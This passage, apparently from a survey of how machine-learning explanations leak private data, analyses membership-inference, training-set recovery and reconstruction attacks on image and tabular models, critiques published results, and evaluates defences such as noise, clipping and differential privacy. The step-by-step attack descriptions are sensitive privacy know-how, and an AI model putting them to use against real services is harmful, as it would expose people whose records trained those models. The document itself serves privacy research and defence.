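A single threshold treats all records alike, although some pictures have large attributions whether or not they were in the training data. Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data*, avoid this problem by estimating what each record's explanation looks like in both cases. They adapted a likelihood-ratio attack that other researchers had designed for losses:

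1. Train many shadow models on similar data, half of them with the record in question and half without it.
2. Ask each shadow model for an explanation of the record, and reduce it to one number $s$, such as the variance or the sum of the absolute attributions.
3. Fit one bell curve to the numbers from models that trained on the record and another to the rest.
4. Get the explanation from the target model and compute how much better the first curve fits its number than the second.

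The last step computes

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(s;\, \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(s;\, \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)},$$

where each $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of a bell curve at $s$. Suppose a busy picture typically scores 8 as a member and 10 as a non-member, while a plain one scores 2 and 3. A threshold of 5 would call the busy picture a non-member and the plain one a member whatever the truth. If the busy picture scores 8.2 and both its curves have a standard deviation of 1, the ratio is about 5, which correctly points towards membership.

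Huang and colleagues attacked vision transformers, a type of image model. Other developers had trained the models on a large public collection, and each model was then trained further on one of five smaller collections. The attack aims to identify members of the smaller collection. The table shows the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% when $s$ is the sum of the absolute attributions. Huang and colleagues didn't report a result for integrated gradients on CIFAR-100.

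| Image collection | Input times gradient | Absolute gradient | Integrated gradients | GradientSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food 101 | 20.3% | 21.0% | 4.4% | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.3% | 9.3% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.2% | 2.1% | – | 0.3% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 1.5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.9% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

At the rates measured on CIFAR-10, an attack using input times gradient on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members would correctly identify 930 members and wrongly flag ten non-members. The simple threshold found only 0.12% of members in the same setting, barely more than guessing would. The AUC rose only from 0.56 to 0.64. The Food 101 figures are less certain because their standard deviation across runs was about 14 points.

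On CIFAR-10, the attack on input times gradient also beat a likelihood-ratio attack on the loss, which found 5.4% of members. This comparison is between explanations alone and the loss alone, so it does not necessarily contradict Shokri and colleagues. Huang and colleagues leave open whether an attacker who has the loss would gain from adding explanations. Losses also bunch up near zero, where a bell curve may fit them badly, so the loss could contain more information than the likelihood-ratio attack extracts. The comparison covers only one dataset, one model design and one explanation method.

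The attack requires substantial resources, because the attacker needs data similar to the target model's training data and must train tens of shadow models, some of them with the record in question. But the attacker needs only one explanation from the target model for each record.

### Using the map to decide which pixels to disturb

An explanation can also help an attacker who ignores the size of its values. In *Please Tell Me More*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024) first confirmed that image explanations reveal little when an attacker reads them directly. A network used to identify members from their Grad-CAM maps was right 49.9% to 50.3% of the time. Giving an attack like that of Shokri and colleagues the explanations as well as the loss also barely changed its true-positive rate at low false-positive rates.

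They then used the maps as a guide to where to damage the picture. Their idea is that a model relies more heavily on the main features of pictures it trained on, so removing those features should reduce its confidence more for members. The attack works as follows:

1. Request an attribution map for the picture and rank its pixels by importance.
2. Replace a growing share of the most important pixels, and record how far the model's confidence falls at each stage. Do the same starting with the least important pixels.
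3. Carry out these steps on a shadow model, whose members the attacker knows, and keep the stages that best separate members from non-members.
4. Train a classifier on those confidence drops, together with the loss and the picture's class.
5. Apply the classifier to pictures tested on the target model.

The attack replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, and gives priority to pixels in smooth areas. Blacking out pixels instead would make the pictures so unnatural that the model's confidence might fall for that reason alone.

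If a model is 99% confident about both a picture it was trained on and one it wasn't, their losses are the same, so the loss can't be used to tell them apart. But if removing the most important fifth of the pixels reduces the model's confidence to 40% for one picture and 70% for the other, the first is more likely to be the one it was trained on. Liu and colleagues found this kind of difference, on average, among pictures with losses below 0.01.

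Sharma, Fok and Thing (2026), in *TIER*, measured a similar effect while developing a training defence. On CIFAR-100, they masked the pixels with the largest gradients and used KL divergence to measure how much the predicted probabilities changed. With 20% of the pixels masked, the average divergence was 4.6 for members and 3.8 for non-members. The difference nearly disappeared when half the pixels were masked. Unlike Liu and colleagues' comparison at low loss, these averages don't separate the effect of membership from that of higher initial confidence.

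These findings are compatible with Shokri and colleagues' explanation, because a training record can lie far enough from the decision boundary that tiny changes have little effect, and still cross it when features it depends on are removed.

### How much the map contributes

Liu and colleagues tested seven explanation methods: SmoothGrad, VarGrad (which measures how much gradients vary under noise), integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, SHAP and LIME. On CIFAR-100, their attack's AUC was between 0.932 and 0.940, compared with at most 0.73 for standard attacks that use only the model's outputs. But their attack also sends many more queries per picture, so they built a version that uses no explanations. It divides the picture into patches of similar colour and texture and disturbs those instead. The table shows the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%.

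| Image collection | Best standard attack on outputs | New attack without explanations | New attack with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5% | 3.9% | 4.3–5.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.0–1.3% |
| CINIC-10 (larger photo collection) | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.8–2.2% |
| GTSRB | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.6–1.4% |

On CIFAR-100, most of the improvement over the standard attacks comes from perturbing the image, and the version without explanations has the same AUC (0.935) as the versions with them. Explanations make a larger difference on CINIC-10, where they roughly quadruple the share of members found. The traffic-sign figures are unreliable because the test used only 1,500 non-members, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% allows just one or two false alarms.

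The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since patches and single pixels may affect the model differently. Another test kept the pixels but ranked them randomly instead of by the Grad-CAM map. The TPR on CIFAR-100 fell from 5.0% to 3.4% and the AUC from 0.938 to 0.918. This suggests that the map contributes, but much less than the comparison with standard attacks implies.

The AUCs of 0.915 to 0.931 that Oksuz and colleagues quote for this attack come from a variant that used maps from the attacker's shadow model. That variant found 2.2% to 3.7% of members, fewer than the version without maps, so using maps from a model other than the target may make the attack less effective than using none.

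The disturbed pictures also improved attacks that already used the loss well. When Liu and colleagues combined their attack with the likelihood-ratio attack on CIFAR-10, the TPR rose from 1.1% to 2.6% with 16 shadow models, and from 7.2% to 8.3% with 256. The finding that explanations add nothing once the loss is known therefore applies only to attacks that read the explanation directly. An attacker who uses the explanation to choose new queries gets information that the original picture's loss doesn't contain. Some of the gain in TPR presumably comes from the extra queries, as in the other experiments.

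This difference also explains why SmoothGrad could be at chance in one study and have the highest TPR on CIFAR-100 in the other. The values in its map may reveal little about membership even though the map ranks the pixels well. Liu and colleagues suggest that more accurate explanations leak more, but the seven methods differ by less than one percentage point on CIFAR-100. *DeepLeak* (2026) also points out that the field has lacked a unified way to compare them.

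The attack still worked when the attacker's pictures came from a different source than the target's. It found 1.0% of members instead of 1.2% when the target was trained on CIFAR-10 and the shadow models on ImageNet. It did worse when the shadow model had a very different architecture, but still did better than the standard attacks.

### When the explanation is a training record

Some services explain a prediction by returning the training records that influenced it most. The influence of a training record $x$ on an input $y$ is the change in the model's loss on $y$ when the developer retrains the model without $x$:

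$$I_y(x) = L(y, \theta_{\text{without } x}) - L(y, \theta).$$

Some explanations return the training records that most influenced a prediction. A training record often strongly influences the model's prediction for that same record, so an outsider can submit a person's record and check whether the explanation returns it. If it does, the outsider knows for certain that the model was trained on that record. This test needs no threshold and produces no false positives.

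Shokri and colleagues tried using explanations to identify which records logistic models were trained on. The models had up to 2,000 training records each. One of them, the Dog/Fish model, classified photographs using features from a larger network.

| Data | Members revealed by the top record | Members revealed by the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 33% | 63% |
| Dog/Fish | 16% | 24% |
| Adult | 10% | 21% |

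As the training set grew, the share of members revealed in this way fell slowly, but their number increased.

Unusual records were often more exposed. If a typical record is removed, many similar ones hold the boundary in place, but an outlier may be the only record shaping the boundary nearby. Birds made up 0.6% of the Dog/Fish pictures, and 64% of them were their own most influential record. In the Hospital data, the top five records revealed every child under ten, although these children made up 0.2% of the patients, or about four in a training set of 2,000. In the Adult data, however, hardly any people under 20 were exposed, probably because almost all of them have low incomes, so the model can predict their incomes without memorizing anyone.

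An outsider can also try to collect the whole training set. Random queries soon stop revealing new records because they keep returning the same few influential ones. Shokri and colleagues' algorithm avoids these by querying inputs that the records already found don't influence. For a logistic model, removing one training record changes the logit for an input $y$ from $w \cdot y + b$ to $w' \cdot y + b'$. The record has no influence where the two are equal. These inputs form a line if there are two features, and a flat surface of $n - 1$ dimensions if there are $n$. The outsider queries a point on that surface next, finds another record, and restricts the search again.

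Each record found leaves one fewer dimension to search, so the method can find roughly as many records as there are features. It recovered 1,790 of the 1,800 Dog/Fish records, which have 2,048 features. For Adult and Hospital, with 104 and 127 features, it recovered only about 92 and 81 of 2,000. A simpler method worked better on data with so few features. It submits each recovered record as a new query and follows the chain of influential records, which revealed significant parts of the training set.

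Oksuz and colleagues also describe an attack by Cohen and colleagues that uses self-influence scores, which normally only insiders can compute.

### Published surrogates

Naretto and colleagues tested membership inference attacks on global surrogates, which are models such as decision trees that approximate the whole target model. According to Allana and colleagues, the attacks succeeded more often on the surrogates and on models that are interpretable by design than on the black-box models. Oksuz and colleagues report that the leakage depended on how closely the surrogate followed the target and how much it overfitted.

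A simple model used to explain a complicated one can leak more than the complicated model does if the owner fits it to the same private records. Suppose a decision tree has a branch for applicants with incomes above 9 and debts between 4.1 and 4.2. If only one training record created that branch, its narrow limits suggest that someone with those figures was in the data. The owner could avoid such branches by requiring each one to cover many records, but the tree would then match the complicated model less closely.

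## Which kinds of explanation leak most

Which explanations leak most depends on what the outsider wants to learn. Raw gradients reveal a great deal about a network's weights, but an outsider trying to reconstruct someone else's image would learn more from a Grad-CAM map. Studies disagree about which methods reveal the most about whether an example was in the training data.

### A separate ordering for each goal

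The table compares the main kinds of explanation. "Theorem" covers proofs and direct calculations from a method's formula. These usually need exact, unscaled numbers. "Matched" means researchers ran the same attack and changed only the explanation. "Weak" means something else changed too, or the comparison lacks a good baseline. A dash marks a gap in the evidence. Membership percentages are true positive rates at a false positive rate of 0.1%, on CIFAR-10 unless marked.

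| Explanation | Weights and boundary | Training membership | Explained input, if stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | Theorem: about $d$ times fewer queries than with outputs alone, for one hidden layer. Matched: 10 queries instead of 1,000 for a small digit network | Matched: 9.3% | Matched: third of four |
| Input times gradient | Theorem: as much as the raw gradient | Matched: 9.3% | Matched: first of four |
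| Integrated gradients | Theorem: a linear model in two queries | Matched: 2.6% | Weak: race with an F1 score of 0.93, against 0.85 from predictions |
| SmoothGrad | Matched: as good as raw gradients in one study, far worse in another | Weak: no better than guessing from its variance | Weak: race with an F1 score of 0.93, against 0.85 from predictions |
| LRP | – | Weak: less than raw gradients | Matched: fourth of four |
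| Grad-CAM | Matched: at most 9.25 points of accuracy | Matched: 5.0% instead of 3.4% when the map guides the attack (CIFAR-100) | Matched: second of four |
| LIME and SHAP | Theorem: SHAP gives a linear model in two queries. Matched: ranking features by score changes fidelity by less than one point | Weak: 4.3–4.5% instead of 3.9% (CIFAR-100) | Theorem: exact SHAP scores give a linear model's input |
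| Counterfactual | Theorem: a linear classifier in one query. Weak: 93% fidelity against 81% | Weak: 77% accuracy against 58% | –, but close to the input by design |
| Influential training records | – | Certain for the 10–33% of members that are their own top record | – |

The places in the last column come from the face reconstructions of Zhao and colleagues.

For all three goals, an explanation calculated from another can't reveal more than the original, because anyone who has the original could do the same calculation. Examples are a heatmap made from an array of attributions and a gradient with its signs removed. This rule applies to the best possible attacks, so a particular attack may still work better on the simpler version. The rule also assumes that the attacker has everything the calculation uses. That isn't true for a thief when the service multiplies a gradient by the input, because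 the thief doesn't have the input.

### What survives for extraction

The evidence best supports ranking raw gradients above processed ones for copying a neural network. The theorem and the matched experiments both show that raw gradients help, although the saving was smaller for larger networks. In tests that swapped one for the other, processed gradients did no better than raw ones. SmoothGrad matched raw gradients when the outsider had real images, but processed gradients did far worse in MEGEX on CIFAR-10. Oksuz and colleagues conclude that the label "gradient-based" matters less than how well the released explanation preserves the signal the attacker needs.

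The ordering below that is a guess. Attribution maps helped when Yan and colleagues used them as training targets, while LIME and SHAP rankings added nothing measurable when Magara and colleagues tested them. But the first result concerns the accuracy of image networks and the second concerns fidelity on tabular data, and both depend on how the attack used the explanation.

Counterfactuals don't fit into this ordering either. For linear classifiers, they help an attacker about as much as gradients do. For deep networks, the experiments are hard to compare because they use different data, targets and baselines. Oksuz and colleagues propose a benchmark that would hold the task and the attacker's background knowledge constant while giving the attacker labels, scores, feature attributions or counterfactuals in turn.

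### Fifteen methods in one membership test

*DeepLeak*, published in January 2026, compares more explanation methods than any of the earlier membership studies. Its attack uses only the explanation, not the label, probabilities or loss. The attacker trains a classifier to distinguish a shadow model's explanations of members from those of non-members, then applies it to the target model's explanations.

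Three of the 15 methods are new here. *Occlusion* covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the class score falls. *Anchors* looks for a small set of image regions that almost always keeps the prediction the same, even when the rest of the image changes. *ProtoDash* returns a few weighted example records that represent a group, such as the inputs the model classifies the same way.

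The table gives the TPR, in percent, at an FPR of 0.1%, with each method at its default settings. A cell has two numbers where the paper's tables report different values.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Traffic signs (GTSRB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 45.44 | 43.32 | 80.80 |
| Deconvolution | 16.08 | 48.48 | 5.84 or 6.64 |
| ProtoDash | 14.90 | 14.90 | 52.96 |
| Guided backpropagation | 10.94 | 45.32 | 6.64 |
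| SmoothGrad | 10.38 | 6.81 or 10.38 | 6.31 |
| LIME | 10.26 | 10.50 or 10.26 | 21.52 |
| VarGrad | 6.78 | 6.68 | 3.52 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 6.70 | 18.00 | 5.78 or 3.72 |
| Absolute gradient | 5.24 | 18.84 | 5.84 or 5.48 |
| SHAP | 5.04 | 11.80 | 28.83 |
| Integrated gradients | 4.88 | 16.42 | 43.52 |
| Input times gradient | 2.40 | 24.68 | 46.37 |
| Occlusion | 1.10 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.00 | 11.82 | 37.61 |
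| Grad-CAM | 0.95 | 6.78 | 0.74 or 0.39 |

On CIFAR-10, the classifier identified 45% of the members from Anchors explanations while wrongly flagging one non-member in a thousand, but it identified less than 1% from Grad-CAM maps.

The order changes a lot between datasets. Integrated gradients rank eleventh on CIFAR-10 and fourth on the traffic signs. Deconvolution leaks the most on CIFAR-100 but leaks less than at least seven other methods on the traffic signs. The rank correlation between CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs is only about 0.3. Only the extremes are fairly stable, with Anchors always in the top three and occlusion always near the bottom.

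DeepLeak concludes that gradient-based methods are the most vulnerable, but its figures don't support this. Anchors and occlusion both alter the input and observe the output, yet they are at opposite ends of the table. The paper also names sparse attributions, extreme gradient values and sensitivity to small input changes as causes of leakage. It bases this on how leakage changed when the researchers varied each method's settings, and gives no correlation across the 15 methods.

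In one of the paper's tables, SmoothGrad, LIME and ProtoDash have identical rates for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the CIFAR-100 entries look like copying errors. Another table gives different CIFAR-100 values for SmoothGrad and LIME, but ProtoDash appears only once, so its CIFAR-100 figure is doubtful.

### Members, or a different kind of picture?

The researchers first tried the attack in the usual way, with the shadow model's members and non-members drawn from the same distribution. On CIFAR-10, it identified between 0.07% and 0.52% of members, depending on which of the seven explanation methods was used, while guessing would identify 0.1%. When the researchers drew the shadow model's non-members from a different distribution, the rates rose to between 0.95% and 10.38%, and SmoothGrad went from the lowest rate of the seven to the highest.

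This change is a problem when the shadow model's training pictures are of one kind and the non-members are of another. The classifier can then separate their explanations by learning what each kind looks like, without learning anything about membership.

Whether recognising the kind of picture would also work on the target depends on where the target's non-members come from. If they are ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures, it doesn't help, because members and non-members are the same kind. It would then be surprising that training on the wrong comparison improved the attack so much. If the target's non-members are also a different kind of picture, high rates are easy to get and are little evidence that the attack detects membership. DeepLeak doesn't identify the source of the different pictures, but it justifies the design by saying that a target's training and test data could come from different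 distributions, which suggests the second case.

The results give this suspicion some support. Guided backpropagation and deconvolution have the two highest rates on CIFAR-100, even though they should be poor at revealing what the network memorised, because they partly reproduce the picture and largely ignore the network's later layers. On the traffic signs, the three methods that multiply by the input or by its difference from a reference (input times gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT) reach 38% to 46%, while the other five methods based on pixel gradients stay below 7%. A classifier that recognises pictures would benefit from both kinds of map. The CIFAR-10 results don't fit as well, since the three multiplying methods all have low rates there.

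An appendix offers another check, since membership attacks usually weaken when a model overfits less. The researchers raised the CIFAR-100 target's test accuracy from 45% to 80% and repeated the attack:

| Method | TPR at 45% test accuracy | TPR at 80% test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 18.00% | 6.12% |
| Integrated gradients | 16.42% | 15.23% |
| SHAP | 11.80% | 12.02% |
| LIME | 10.50% | 9.85% |
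| SmoothGrad | 6.81% | 6.59% |
| Grad-CAM | 6.78% | 5.91% |
| VarGrad | 6.68% | 6.23% |

Except for Grad-CAM++, the rates hardly moved. The paper takes this as evidence that leakage comes mainly from the explanation method rather than poor generalisation, although its main text says that leakage correlates strongly with overfitting. An attack that recognises the kind of picture would produce the same result, because better generalisation doesn't change what the pictures look like. But the test doesn't rule out a genuine membership attack, because a model with 80% test accuracy may still get nearly every training picture right, which would leave a gap of almost 20 points for such an attack to use.

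In the default setting, the attacker also has some of the target's training pictures, because the shadow model is trained on a subset of them amounting to a fifth of the members. A classifier that remembered those pictures could recognise them in the target's explanations. The researchers checked this on CIFAR-10 by training the shadow model on pictures the target hadn't used. The rate for LIME fell from 10.26% to 4.6% and for SmoothGrad from 10.38% to 5.72%, while VarGrad rose from 6.78% to 8.95% and the other four changed less. So the overlap doesn't explain most of the seven results, but removing it dropped LIME from second place to sixth. The paper has no such test for the other eight methods, which include Anchors and deconvolution.

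The choice of shadow model matters just as much. When the attacker used DenseNet-161 to imitate a target with the much smaller MobileNetV2 design, the rates fell to zero for deconvolution, guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM++, but rose to about 7% for integrated gradients and the absolute gradient.

DeepLeak reports the best of 20 runs with different random seeds. This can't explain the large rates, because with 10,000 non-members, the best of 20 purely random attacks would find about 0.2% of members. But picking the best run favours methods whose results vary widely between runs, and the paper gives no averages or spreads to show which methods those are. The traffic-sign test again has only 1,500 non-members, so its true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.4%.

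It is also unclear how much the target models overfitted. Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on 10,000 CIFAR images. DeepLeak describes MobileNetV2 networks trained on 50,000, yet reports the same training and test accuracies as Liu and colleagues to three decimals. Its figures for earlier attacks also match theirs almost exactly. DeepLeak's headline claim that default explanations leak up to 74.9% more than earlier work reported therefore seems to compare attacks on different target models.

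The study shows that a trained classifier can extract far more information from explanations than a variance threshold can under these conditions. It doesn't establish how much of that information reflects membership, and its ranking of explanation methods is too unstable to guide a choice between them.

### Why the membership studies disagree

Results for SmoothGrad vary widely, and much of the disagreement comes from what information each attack uses. Shokri and colleagues mainly used the size of the attributions, and their attack on SmoothGrad did no better than guessing. Liu and colleagues got their highest rate on CIFAR-100 with SmoothGrad, using only the ranking of the pixels. DeepLeak's classifier takes in the whole map, including any outline of the picture, and SmoothGrad comes fifth of 15 on CIFAR-10. Shokri and colleagues also computed SmoothGrad differently from DeepLeak. They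 averaged signed gradients, which can cancel, while DeepLeak's formula averages the gradients' absolute values.

If the attack uses only the ranking, that would also explain why the seven methods Liu and colleagues tested gave similar rates on CIFAR-100, from 4.3% to 5.2%. Two maps with very different numbers can still highlight the same dog. When the researchers gave the attack more information about the loss, by tracking how it changed while they trained a copy of the target, the rates rose to between 15.7% and 16.5%, still with almost no difference between methods.

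The small remaining differences aren't stable. When Liu and colleagues ran the attack without the loss, using only the picture's class and the drops in confidence, Grad-CAM came first with 3.2%, and SmoothGrad fell from first place to sixth with 2.3%.

How much a map changes when the model has trained on the picture doesn't predict the ranking either. Liu and colleagues compared maps of the same CIFAR-100 pictures from a model that had trained on them and one that hadn't, using a similarity score that equals 1 for identical maps. Grad-CAM maps scored 0.73 and integrated gradients maps only 0.12, but integrated gradients ranked in the middle. Integrated gradients maps may differ that much between any two separately trained networks.

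Huang and colleagues, who compared each record with its own expected values, found the most consistent ordering of methods for attacks that use the size of attributions. In every dataset where they tested all four methods, the absolute gradient and input times gradient leaked more than integrated gradients, which leaked more than GradientSHAP. Their rates on the traffic signs were much lower than DeepLeak's. Integrated gradients revealed 0.4% of members in their test and 43.52% in DeepLeak's, although the target models also differed.

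### Why the published numbers can't be ranked

Oksuz and colleagues compared 25 studies and concluded that no family of explanations is uniformly unsafe. The risk depends on which signal the explanation contains, how the attacker gets it, and what the attacker wants and already knows. For example, one attacker can use SHAP scores to choose which feature to change next, while another can use the same scores to form an equation for a stranger's income.

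More detail increases leakage only when it is relevant to the attack. Several diverse counterfactuals help extraction, for example, and several Grad-CAM maps help reconstruction. An explanation can be useful to a person and still lack the exact numbers that an attack needs.

The published figures can't be used to rank explanations by how much they leak, partly because studies use different baselines. For example, the attack by Liu and colleagues beat the standard ones on CIFAR-100, but most of the gain came from a better attack method rather than from the explanation maps.

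The metrics differ too. A fidelity of 93% describes a copied model, an AUC of 0.93 a membership test, and an image-similarity score of 0.90 a reconstructed picture. Even two true-positive rates can mislead if they allow different rates of false alarms. Oksuz and colleagues report that Pawelczyk and colleagues' counterfactual attack found 5.13% of members in a dataset of home-equity loans, about five times the rate from guessing. DeepLeak reports 4.88% for integrated gradients on CIFAR-10, which is about 49 times the rate from guessing because it allows only a tenth of the false-alarm rate.

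Attacks also differ in which records they target. Pawelczyk and colleagues' results include settings where the attack barely beat guessing, whereas Ma, Zhai and colleagues (2024), in *Label-only membership inference attack based on model explanation*, select records that they expect to be vulnerable and accept that the attack will miss the rest. A high success rate on such records can't be compared with an average over all records.

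"One query" has no fixed meaning, so Oksuz and colleagues recommend that researchers report the number of requests and, for each reply, its size, its precision, the number of alternative explanations it contains and, where possible, the model evaluations used to produce it.

The studies also cover some kinds of explanation more than others. Eight of the 25 use counterfactuals, while SHAP and raw gradients appear in six each, and explanations of graph models appear only in recent work on extraction. Allana and colleagues reviewed 57 studies dating up to the end of 2024. The only attacks that used guided backpropagation were for membership inference, and none used LRP to copy a model. The review also found no attacks that use explanations for *property inference*, which is learning a fact about the training data as a whole, such as the ratio of men to women.

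## What defences protect, and what they leave open

A service can defend itself by changing the explanations it releases, the way it trains the model, the data its explainer uses, or the rules on who may ask for what. These measures protect different things, and Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no single one blocks all five routes by which explanations reach outsiders.

### Releasing less detail

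Rounding alone is a weak defence. For the toy lender's applicant with an approval probability of 0.88, the gradient of the probability is about $(0.21, -0.31)$. Rounding to one decimal gives $(0.2, -0.3)$, which is still exactly proportional to the weights $(2, -3)$.

Releasing only the ranks of the features, without their scores, hides more. If the lender says only that debt mattered most and income second, nobody can solve equations for the weights or for a stranger's income. But ranks don't stop attacks that don't use the scores. The membership attack by Liu and colleagues, for example, needs only the order of the pixels to decide which ones to disturb.

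A service can also score whole regions of an image instead of pixels. With 20 regions, a reply for a 224-by-224 colour image contains 20 numbers instead of 150,528. *DeepLeak* found that LIME and SHAP leaked less about membership when they used suitably chosen regions, and that fewer regions generally meant less leakage. But the borders of the regions usually follow the edges of objects, so a thief may still see the objects' outlines.

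Withholding a detail helps only if the outsider can't work it out. Withholding LIME's bin edges doesn't help, since CUTPURSE did as well with edges calculated from the attacker's own data.

### Clipping, masking and noise

*DeepLeak* also proposes defences for all 15 methods it attacked. For methods with adjustable settings, such as SmoothGrad and LIME, it searches for settings that leak less. Five methods have no settings, including the absolute gradient and deconvolution, so it alters their finished maps:

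1. Clip every value to a fixed range, so that extreme attributions no longer stand out.
2. Mask weak attributions by setting values below a threshold to zero.
3. Add Gaussian noise.

For example, with attributions $(6, -3, 0.2)$, a range from −2 to 4 and a threshold of 0.5, clipping gives $(4, -2, 0.2)$ and masking then gives $(4, 0, 0)$. Adding noise might change this to $(4.3, -0.1, 0.2)$. The published masking rule sets every value below the threshold to zero, so a positive threshold also deletes all evidence against the class.

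A search over about 20 combinations of range, threshold and noise level picks the one that best balances leakage against utility. *DeepLeak* reports that its defences reduce leakage by 46.5% to 95%, though the individual reductions in its main table range from 54% to 100%. Anchors remained the leakiest method on the two CIFAR datasets, where the attack still found 14% and 20% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

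The cost is harder to judge, because the paper measures utility by *sensitivity*, the largest change in the explanation $E$ when the input changes slightly:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le r}\; \lVert E(x+\delta) - E(x)\rVert.$$

Low sensitivity counts as high utility, so a service that returned the same picture for every input would leak nothing and get a perfect score, even though the picture would explain nothing. The researchers also considered measuring faithfulness, but dropped it because its values ranged from tens for some methods to tens of thousands for others. The reported utility loss of 3.3% is the average increase in sensitivity over the eight cases where sensitivity rose, and it fell in most of the others.

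In the paper's test of each step on traffic signs, the attack without a defence found 5.48% of members from the absolute gradient.

| Steps applied | Members found | Change in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | 1.72% | −10% |
| Masking | 0.00% | +114% |
| Noise | 0.13% | −88% |
| Clipping, masking, noise | 0.00% | −89% |

By this measure, adding random numbers made the maps far more useful. That is odd even if we accept the measure, because adding different noise to each map should make the maps of two similar inputs differ more. The result would make sense if both maps received the same noise and the software divided their difference by the size of the map, which noise increases.

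These reductions may also overstate the protection. The published procedure runs an attack model on the altered maps, but the attacker never adapts to the defence. On CIFAR-10, the rate for four methods fell to 0.00%, below the 0.1% that guessing would achieve. The maps may still have contained information that the attack model was no longer suited to extract. An attacker who applied the same defence to their shadow model's maps might do better.

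### Averaging the noise away

If a service adds independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each reply, the average of $n$ replies has noise of only

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

If the toy lender adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each component of its gradient, $(2, -3)$, a single reply is typically off by about 1 per feature. Averaging the replies to 100 identical queries reduces the error to about 0.1, and averaging 10,000 reduces it to about 0.01.

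The service could always return the same noisy answer for the same input. The outsider would then query slightly different inputs from the same cell of a ReLU network, which share a gradient but have different noise. If the service instead used the same noise for every input, the noise would cancel when the outsider subtracted one gradient from another, as the exact recovery algorithm already does.

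Averaging doesn't help a thief who has only one stolen report, so noise protects a private input better than it protects the weights.

Some attacks work without removing the distortion. Distorting the maps changed the accuracy of Yan and colleagues' data-free extraction attack by at most 0.65 points, perhaps because a surrogate can learn from many distorted maps if they are roughly right on average.

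Protecting a model's predictions doesn't protect its explanations. MemGuard, a defence against membership inference, adds noise to the model's probabilities to confuse the attacker's classifier. Liu and colleagues' explanation-guided attack still reached an AUC of 0.872 to 0.885 against it. When Sharma and colleagues tested MemGuard on traffic signs, it lowered the share of training-set members found with integrated gradients only from 36.1% to 33.2%.

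### Training with differential privacy

*Differential privacy* limits how much any one record can affect the result of a computation. A training procedure $A$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

In differential privacy, a smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions. The usual training method, DP-SGD, limits how far each record can move the weights in one step, then adds noise to that step.

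The definition directly limits membership inference. If $S$ contains the models for which an attack would flag a certain person's record, then

$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{FPR} + \delta.$$

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attack can find at most about 0.27% of members when $\varepsilon = 1$ and 2% when $\varepsilon = 3$. When $\varepsilon = 8$, the formula gives 298%, so it sets no limit. Private training with a large $\varepsilon$ may still work well in practice, but only experiments can show whether it does.

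Explanations of a private model keep its privacy guarantee if the service computes them from the finished model and the caller's input, without using the training data again. Patel, Shokri and Zick make this *post-processing* argument explicit, according to Oksuz and colleagues. Each possible explanation corresponds to the set of models that would produce it. The definition of privacy covers every set of models, so it also covers every set of explanations. The guarantee holds for any number of queries and for attacks that nobody has invented yet.

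The guarantee limits what an outsider can learn about any past customer, but it doesn't cover the weights. If private training gives the toy lender the weights $(2.1, -2.8)$, one gradient query reveals both.

The definition doesn't cover a new applicant's input either, because that input was never in the training data. If the model is linear, someone who steals the applicant's SHAP scores and knows the model's weights and background averages can still work out the applicant's income, however the lender trained the model.

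The post-processing guarantee also fails when the explainer goes back to the training data. In the experiments of Ezzeddine and colleagues, the counterfactual generator used the target's training set even when the model itself was private. With $\varepsilon = 3$ on the brain-wave data, adding counterfactuals raised the membership attack's accuracy from 27% to 79%. This is weak evidence of how much leaked, because precision stayed between 67% and 69%, and calling every record a member may have given about 74% accuracy. Even so, a service that returns a training record as an explanation reveals that record, whatever the model's $\varepsilon$.

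*DeepLeak* compared its own defence with private training at $\varepsilon = 8$ on CIFAR-10. With private training, the attack's rate fell from 10.38% to 0.19% for SmoothGrad, but only from 14.90% to 13.84% for ProtoDash, which returns example records. For Anchors, it fell only from 45.44% to 41.79%, and on CIFAR-100 it rose from 43% to 62%. This fits the suspicion that the attack on Anchors detects the kind of picture rather than whether the picture was in the training data, since private training doesn't change what the pictures look like.

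Private training also reduces accuracy. In Ezzeddine and colleagues' tests, accuracy on the brain-wave data fell from 96% to 90% with $\varepsilon = 10$ and to 82% with $\varepsilon = 1$. On a dataset for locating people indoors from Wi-Fi signals, it fell from 100% to 86% with $\varepsilon = 10$ and to 40% with $\varepsilon = 1$.

### Training against one attack

TIER, which Sharma and colleagues published in July 2026, gives up the formal guarantee to keep more accuracy. It targets Liu and colleagues' attack, which removes important pixels and watches how far the model's confidence falls. During training, TIER does the same to the model. After five warm-up rounds, it finds the pixels with the largest gradients, masks the top 5%, 10% and 20%, and adds two penalties to the usual loss:

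$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,(L_{\text{KL}} + \beta L_{\text{var}}).$$

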